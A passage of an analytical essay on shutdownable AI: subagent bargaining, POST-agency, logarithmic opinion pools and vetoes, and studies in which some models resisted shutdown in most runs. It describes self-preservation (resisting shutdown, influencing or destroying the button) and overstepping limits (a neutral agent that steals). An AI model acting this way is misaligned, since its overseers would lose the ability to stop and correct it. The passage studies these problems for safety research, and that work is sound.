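A.H. did not intend the essay to refute the proposal and acknowledged not fully understanding its use of counterfactuals. Wentworth replied that the counterfactuals were the main thing missing from A.H.'s model, because they remove the incentive to manipulate the button. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident, however, in the claim that they remove this incentive. They worry that bets with outsiders who use ordinary probabilities might give the agent a reason to influence the button.

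The proposal also gives the agent no reason to protect the button. The shutdown member assumes that someone will press the button whatever happens, so it would not veto a plan that removed the button. The task member expects nobody to press the button, so it would hopefully not bother to remove it. But the agent could still destroy the button, or kill the people who would press it, as a side effect of its work.

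### A shutdown member content to do nothing

Wentworth and Lorell consider the choice of default action the most important new problem in their design. They want a default that is not too bad by human standards. Doing nothing is the obvious candidate, but it may also be the outcome the shutdown member most prefers.

Suppose the added member values idleness at 1, its maximum, and the least disruptive piece of useful work at 0.95. Any useful work then leaves that member at least 0.05 below its disagreement point, so it vetoes all work, and the agent is safe but useless. Idleness is an efficient default, so it stands, like the default of obeying in the earlier example. Giving the task member more weight would not help.

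The shutdown member will negotiate only if an agreement can give it something better than the default. For example, it might assign a value of 0.6 to the default of doing nothing, which leaves the machinery running, and a value of 1 to an orderly shutdown, with all machinery stopped and secured. The members could then agree that the agent will work now and shut down properly if someone presses the button. If the work made the shutdown slightly less orderly and reduced its value to 0.95, the shutdown member would still gain 0.35 over the default.

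However, a deadlock would now leave machinery running with nobody in charge of it. Making the default bad enough that the shutdown member will negotiate may also make it bad for people.

A similar difficulty affects bargaining power. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of it to the task member, so that designers can see how the agent behaves when it mainly pursues its task. One commenter doubted that this was possible while every member had an absolute veto, since a member could demand an equal share and threaten to block everything if it didn't get one. The weights in a Nash product specify an unequal division, but a member that can commit to a threat can refuse it. The commenter considered making some members' vetoes less likely to work, but thought this would undermine the design.

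### False beliefs and long-term plans

Another commenter objected that each member has to be very wrong about the chance of shutdown, and that this mistake may be hard for designers to maintain and may spread to the member's other beliefs. The person who replied agreed. A different commenter asked how the members could keep working while believing a contradiction. The answer was partly that the assumption about the button is built into how the members plan. In a sense, any agent that follows causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by what they cause, acts as though it believed such an assumption rather than its actual beliefs.

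The assumption can still cost the agent money. Suppose both members value money and have equal weights and equal gains at stake. For small bets, the agent would act as though the chance of a press were 50 per cent, whatever the evidence. If the true chance were 10 per cent, a ticket that pays $1 when nobody presses the button would be worth 90 cents, but the agent would sell it for 60 cents.

One suggested repair is to add a third member that uses realistic probabilities and cares only about making money from the other two members' bets. This should correct the agent's prices, but nobody in the discussion had a good argument about whether it would also bring back the incentive to influence the button.

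The commenter who objected to the false beliefs also worried about long-term investments. Suppose an investment yields -1 now and 10 at every later step, while the default yields 0. A shutdown member that expects shutdown at the next step considers only the initial loss, so it may veto a plan that is excellent for the other members.

The reply was that the two members have different utility functions, so an action that lowers the task member's utility need not lower the shutdown member's. If the shutdown member cares only about an orderly shutdown, it has no reason to object to spending money. It should still object to investments that would be hard to stop, such as a factory that runs itself. Whether the agent can invest therefore depends on how well its designers write the shutdown member's utility function. The proposal assumes that this problem is already solved.

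An agent that runs for a long time needs more members. Wentworth and Lorell suggest one for each time at which someone might first press the button, and one for the case in which nobody ever does. An agent that runs for 1,000 steps would have about a thousand members, each with a veto. A plan that was bad only if the button was first pressed at step 400 would fail, even if a press at that step was very unlikely.

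### Ignoring the chance of shutdown

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes an agent that knows it can affect the chance of shutdown but does not care about that chance. *POST* stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, ending in shutdown. The agent may prefer one ten-step life to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step life and a twenty-step life, however good or bad either is. Thornley takes this to mean that the agent chooses between them at random.

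This does not mean that it tosses a coin over whether to resist shutdown. A competent agent gives every possible length some probability whatever it does, so its real choices are between lotteries that cover the same lengths. Thornley argues that it will then satisfy *Neutrality*, which means that it never pays to shift probability from one length to another. In one example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend a paperclip on resisting it:

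| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each trajectory length, finds that allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, and so allows it. Thornley expects resistance to use some time and energy in almost every real situation, leaving less for the agent's goals.

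Neutrality does not determine what the agent chooses when one option is better for a short life and another for a long one. Thornley therefore adds conditions under which the agent sums its expected utilities for the different lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose it can make $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. The first plan makes $1 whether its life is short or long, for a total of 2. The second makes nothing in a short life and $3 in a long one, for a total of 3, so the agent chooses the second plan.

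If the agent multiplied these figures instead, the first plan would score 1 × 1 = 1 and the investment 0 × 3 = 0. Zero-outcome aversion would stop the agent from making any investment that left it with nothing if it shut down early. When the agent adds the figures, a zero after early shutdown no longer makes the whole score zero. Ignoring the probabilities is still enough to stop it from giving anything up to live longer.

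*Why Not Subagents?* suggests that an agent without these preferences would acquire them through bargaining. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it, so it doesn't need to change its preferences. Some philosophers call this kind of commitment irrational, but Thornley argues that for designers it matters only whether an agent can do it.

Designers can train such an agent by reducing its reward when it repeatedly chooses lives of the same length. Because the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose between lengths at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to reinforcement-learning agents and language models.

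A neutral agent can still try to avoid bad news, like the agent with the mechanical arm. In Thornley's version of the coin example, the agent may build a robot that prevents shutdown only if the coin toss is profitable. Thornley expects this to be rare, because building the robot costs something. In the example, a free robot raises the agent's total from 4.5 to about 5.3, but a robot that costs $1 is a bad investment.

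A more serious drawback is that a neutral agent can be reckless. Suppose an agent's goal is to increase its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and if it is still running at the next step, it will add another $100. Stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1 to 99 per cent, so the user can expect about $100 from honest work and about $3 from theft. The agent steals anyway, because theft brings in an extra dollar whether or not the agent is shut down early. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high *safety tax*, meaning a loss of performance, and that whether this loss is justified depends on how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

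Thornley accepts that the recklessness is a drawback, but replies that people can shut down the agent that steals and retrain it. If the agent learns to dislike breaking the law enough to value the stolen $2 at zero, honest work becomes the better option for both lengths, and it stops stealing.

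## Subagents as probability distributions, where a zero is a veto

So far, each member of a composite agent has had a utility function, and a zero has meant that the member gains nothing. We can instead describe each member by a probability distribution over outcomes and combine the distributions by a geometric mean. If any member then assigns an outcome zero probability, the composite agent does too.

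### Two ways to pool probabilities

Statisticians use *opinion pools* to combine several people's forecasts into one. If member *i* has weight $w_i$ and gives outcome *o* the probability $P_i(o)$, the *linear pool* is the ordinary weighted average:

$$P_{\text{lin}}(o)=\sum_i w_i\,P_i(o).$$

The *logarithmic pool* takes the weighted geometric mean for each outcome, then divides by the total *Z* so that the results add up to one:

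$$P_{\log}(o)=\frac1Z\prod_i P_i(o)^{w_i}.$$

Suppose an agent can either shut down or carry on, and has two equally weighted members. The first gives shutdown a probability of one in a million and the second gives it one half. The geometric means are about 0.0007 for shutdown and 0.707 for carrying on, so the logarithmic pool gives shutdown a probability of about 0.1 per cent. The linear pool gives it about 25 per cent.

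*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the logarithmic pool as the geometric mean of the members' odds. The first member's odds of shutdown are one to a million and the second's are one to one, so the pool's are one to a thousand. If the first member's probability becomes a million times smaller, the pool's becomes a thousand times smaller:

| First member's probability of shutdown | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
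|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 30% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 25% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0001% | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 25% |

In the last row, the first member has vetoed shutdown. *Distributed Bayesian Filtering using Logarithmic Opinion Pool for Dynamic Sensor Networks* (2017) credits this observation about vetoes to a 1986 review by Genest and Zidek. Like a zero gain, a zero probability vetoes an outcome at any positive weight. But if the first member had a weight of 1/100 and gave shutdown one chance in a million instead of zero, the composite would still shut down about 47 per cent of the time.

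Vetoes can also conflict. If one member rules out shutdown and the other rules out carrying on, both geometric means are zero and can't be rescaled to add up to one. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) excludes zeros from the members' distributions for this reason.

With a third outcome, conflicting vetoes can make shutdown certain. Suppose one member gives plan A 90 per cent, plan B 0 per cent and shutdown 10 per cent, while the other gives plan A 0 per cent, plan B 90 per cent and shutdown 10 per cent. Shutdown is the only outcome that neither member vetoes, so the logarithmic pool gives it 100 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under the linear pool.

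### Forecasts and wants

The usual argument for the logarithmic pool concerns forecasts. Dietrich and List explain that it gives the same result whether the members update on shared evidence before or after pooling. Suppose the agent whose members give a shutdown probabilities of one in a million and one half sees evidence that is ten times as likely if a shutdown is coming as if it is not. The logarithmic pool's probability rises to about 1 per cent in either order. The linear pool's probability rises to 77 per cent if the members pool first, but only to 45 per cent if they update first.

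In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Lee and colleagues apply the same formula to preferences. They borrow an idea from active inference, a theory in which agents predict the outcomes they try to bring about. For example, an agent that likes cats assigns a high probability to petting one. On this reading, a member that assigns an outcome zero probability detests that outcome and refuses to accept it.

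This interpretation makes a veto easier to understand but harder to justify by the argument about evidence. A subagent may give shutdown a probability of zero because it thinks nobody will ever order one, or because it would hate to be shut down. Better evidence should correct the first subagent's factual mistake, but the second may already know exactly what is going to happen.

### When joining benefits every member

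Lee and colleagues ask when members do better together than alone. They take a member's welfare from an outcome to be the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of text. Member *i*'s *welfare gap* is

$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P_i]-\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i],$$

where *P* is the composite's distribution. The first term is the welfare the member expects if outcomes follow the composite's distribution, and the second is what it expects if they follow its own. A group is *unanimously compositional* if no member's gap is negative, and strictly so if every gap is positive.

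With only two outcomes, they prove that two members with different distributions can never form a logarithmic pool in which one gains and the other does not lose. If $x_i$ is a member's probability of shutdown and *x* is the composite's, the gap is

$$\Delta_i=(x-x_i)\,\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}.$$

A member that gives either outcome, shutdown or its alternative, a probability above one half therefore gains only if the composite gives that outcome an even higher probability. But the pool's odds always lie between the members' odds, so the pool cannot be more lopsided than its most lopsided member, and that member loses. This holds for any number of members.

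For example, if two equally weighted members give shutdown probabilities of 10 and 40 per cent, the pool gives it 21 per cent. The first member loses and the second gains. If they give it 10 and 60 per cent, the pool gives it 29 per cent and both lose. In the example where the probabilities are one in a million and one half, the first member loses slightly and the second is indifferent, because a member with even odds gets the same welfare from either outcome.

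If the only question is whether to shut down, no composite can benefit some of the disagreeing members without harming others. This doesn't imply that the agent will resist shutdown, because the pool still has a definite probability of shutting down and the theorem is symmetric between the two outcomes. But the result does suggest that members free to leave would have a reason to leave.

### A third outcome

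With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. Lee and colleagues prove this with members that share a favourite outcome but differ over the unlikely alternatives. To apply their construction to a shutdown order, suppose the agent can also pause and wait for further instructions:

| | Pause | Carry on | Shut down | Each member's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task member alone | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | −0.33 |
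| Approval member alone | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% | −0.33 |
| Logarithmic pool | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% | −0.20 |
| Linear pool | 89.9% | 5.05% | 5.05% | −0.56 |

Each member gives the other's second choice a very low probability, so the logarithmic pool nearly eliminates both second choices and concentrates on pausing. Both members gain because each gives pausing the highest probability. If we swapped the labels so that shutdown was the shared favourite, the composite would shut down 97.8 per cent of the time, and both members would gain just as much.

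A third outcome makes agreement possible but does not guarantee it. Lee and colleagues also prove that, for some groups, no choice of positive weights lets every member gain.

Whether everyone gains can depend on how we describe the outcomes. If we combine pausing and carrying on into a single outcome, "stay on", the task member gives shutdown a probability of 0.1 per cent and the approval member gives it 10 per cent. Their logarithmic pool gives it about 1 per cent, but now the approval member gains and the task member loses. The agent is the same, and we have only stopped distinguishing between two ways of staying on. The two-outcome theorem is therefore weak evidence of conflict inside a real agent, which can nearly always respond to an order in more than two ways.

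Under the linear pool, members with different distributions can never form a group in which some gain and none lose, however many outcomes there are. The linear pool amounts to a random dictatorship, like the lottery over members considered earlier as a disagreement point. The proof of the theorem averages the members' welfare gaps:

$$\sum_i w_i\Delta_i=\Big[\sum_i w_i H(P_i)-H(P)\Big]-\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_i).$$

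*H* is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is, and KL is a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A mixture of different distributions is less predictable than its components are on average, so the bracket is negative. Subtracting the last sum, which is positive, lowers the total further. The average gap is therefore negative, so at least one member loses.

### A zero probability is not a zero gain

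In the earlier example of a shutdown order, the task member valued obeying at 0 and defying at 8, while the approval member valued them at 6 and 1. To pool these preferences, we first turn them into probabilities. Lee and colleagues use the *softmax* function, which makes each outcome's probability proportional to *e* raised to its utility. The task member gives obeying a probability of about 0.03 per cent, and the approval member gives it 99.3 per cent. When the two are pooled with equal weights, the composite obeys about 18 per cent of the time.

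The task member therefore has no veto, even though obeying is a zero outcome for it when its disagreement point is its worst outcome. It would give obeying a probability of exactly zero only if it assigned obeying a utility of minus infinity.

The pool needs no disagreement point. Adding 10 to both of the task member's utilities multiplies both exponentials by the same number, which cancels when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one, so the composite still obeys 18 per cent of the time. Under the expected-gains rule, moving the disagreement point changed the composite from always obeying to never obeying.

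The pool depends instead on the units of utility, which do not affect a Nash product. If we double the task member's utilities, its distribution becomes more lopsided, and the composite obeys only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The logarithmic pool is closer to Harsanyi's weighted sum, although its formula looks like a Nash product. Lee and colleagues derive the pool by taking a weighted average of the members' utilities and applying softmax.

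The welfare gap measures whether a member benefits by comparing the composite with the member's own distribution, which serves as a baseline. Like a disagreement point, this baseline describes what the member would get by acting alone. But it is not a separate input to the pool, and changing it also changes what the member wants.

### Where exact zeros can come from

Lee and colleagues assume that every member gives every outcome a positive probability, so their main theorems don't cover exact vetoes. Unlike the floors discussed earlier, this assumption sets no minimum probability, so a member can still come arbitrarily close to a veto.

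The assumption suits language models, which usually end in a softmax layer. The model computes a score for every *token* (a word or piece of a word), and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Since *e* raised to any finite number is positive, no token gets exactly zero, although a computer may round a tiny probability to zero. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a drawback, because it leaves a small chance of choosing a nonsensical token.

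Methods for choosing the next token often remove that chance. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the *k* highest-scoring tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold *p*. *Sparsemax*, a replacement for softmax, can give low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero.

These methods can veto an option even when no member gives it zero probability. If we treat the choice between shutting down and carrying on as a single token, the logarithmic pool in the first example gives carrying on 99.9 per cent. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 95 per cent would therefore keep only carrying on, and the agent would never shut down. The linear pool gives one option 75 per cent and the other 25 per cent, so the same threshold would keep both.

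### Looking for members inside a model

A designer might try to make a language model more obedient by giving more weight to a member that favours obeying. Lee and colleagues prove that if the composite's behaviour must stay nearly the same, strengthening one member can force an opposed member to strengthen too. Suppose three equally weighted members assign obeying probabilities of 90, 50 and 10 per cent, so the composite obeys half the time. If training raises the first member's weight to one half without changing the composite's behaviour, the third member's weight must also rise to one half.

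They use this to explain the *Waluigi effect*, in which training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. The explanation depends on the limit on how much behaviour can change. If training is allowed to make the agent more obedient overall, the third member does not need to gain weight.

Such an account is hard to check against a real model because many different groups of subagents can produce the same behaviour. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution without zeros can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different members. A composite that shuts down 0.1 per cent of the time might have two equally weighted members that shut down 0.0001 and 50 per cent of the time, or 0.0009 and 10 per cent. Lee and colleagues also say that the members in their theory need not correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona.

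Some researchers have looked for personas directly. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) reports finding, without further training, parts of a model's network that specialise in particular personas. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) compares personas in four models' internal activity with those in their written reasoning. The match was better than random for all four models, but beat a baseline based on label frequencies for only two. Finding a persona does not show that it has its own preferences, or that the model combines personas by multiplying their probabilities.

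Shutdown experiments reveal even less about internal structure. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. In a similar test, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs once its instructions clearly put shutdown first, even when the researchers told it they would wipe and replace it. If that model is a logarithmic pool, these runs rule out a member that gives shutdown zero probability whatever the instructions. They don't show whether the model has members at all, since a single goal of following instructions could produce the same behaviour. Google DeepMind also notes that the results leave room for a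 mild preference for self-preservation. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that a small model's choice to keep running in a two-way test does not show that it has a self-preservation objective.
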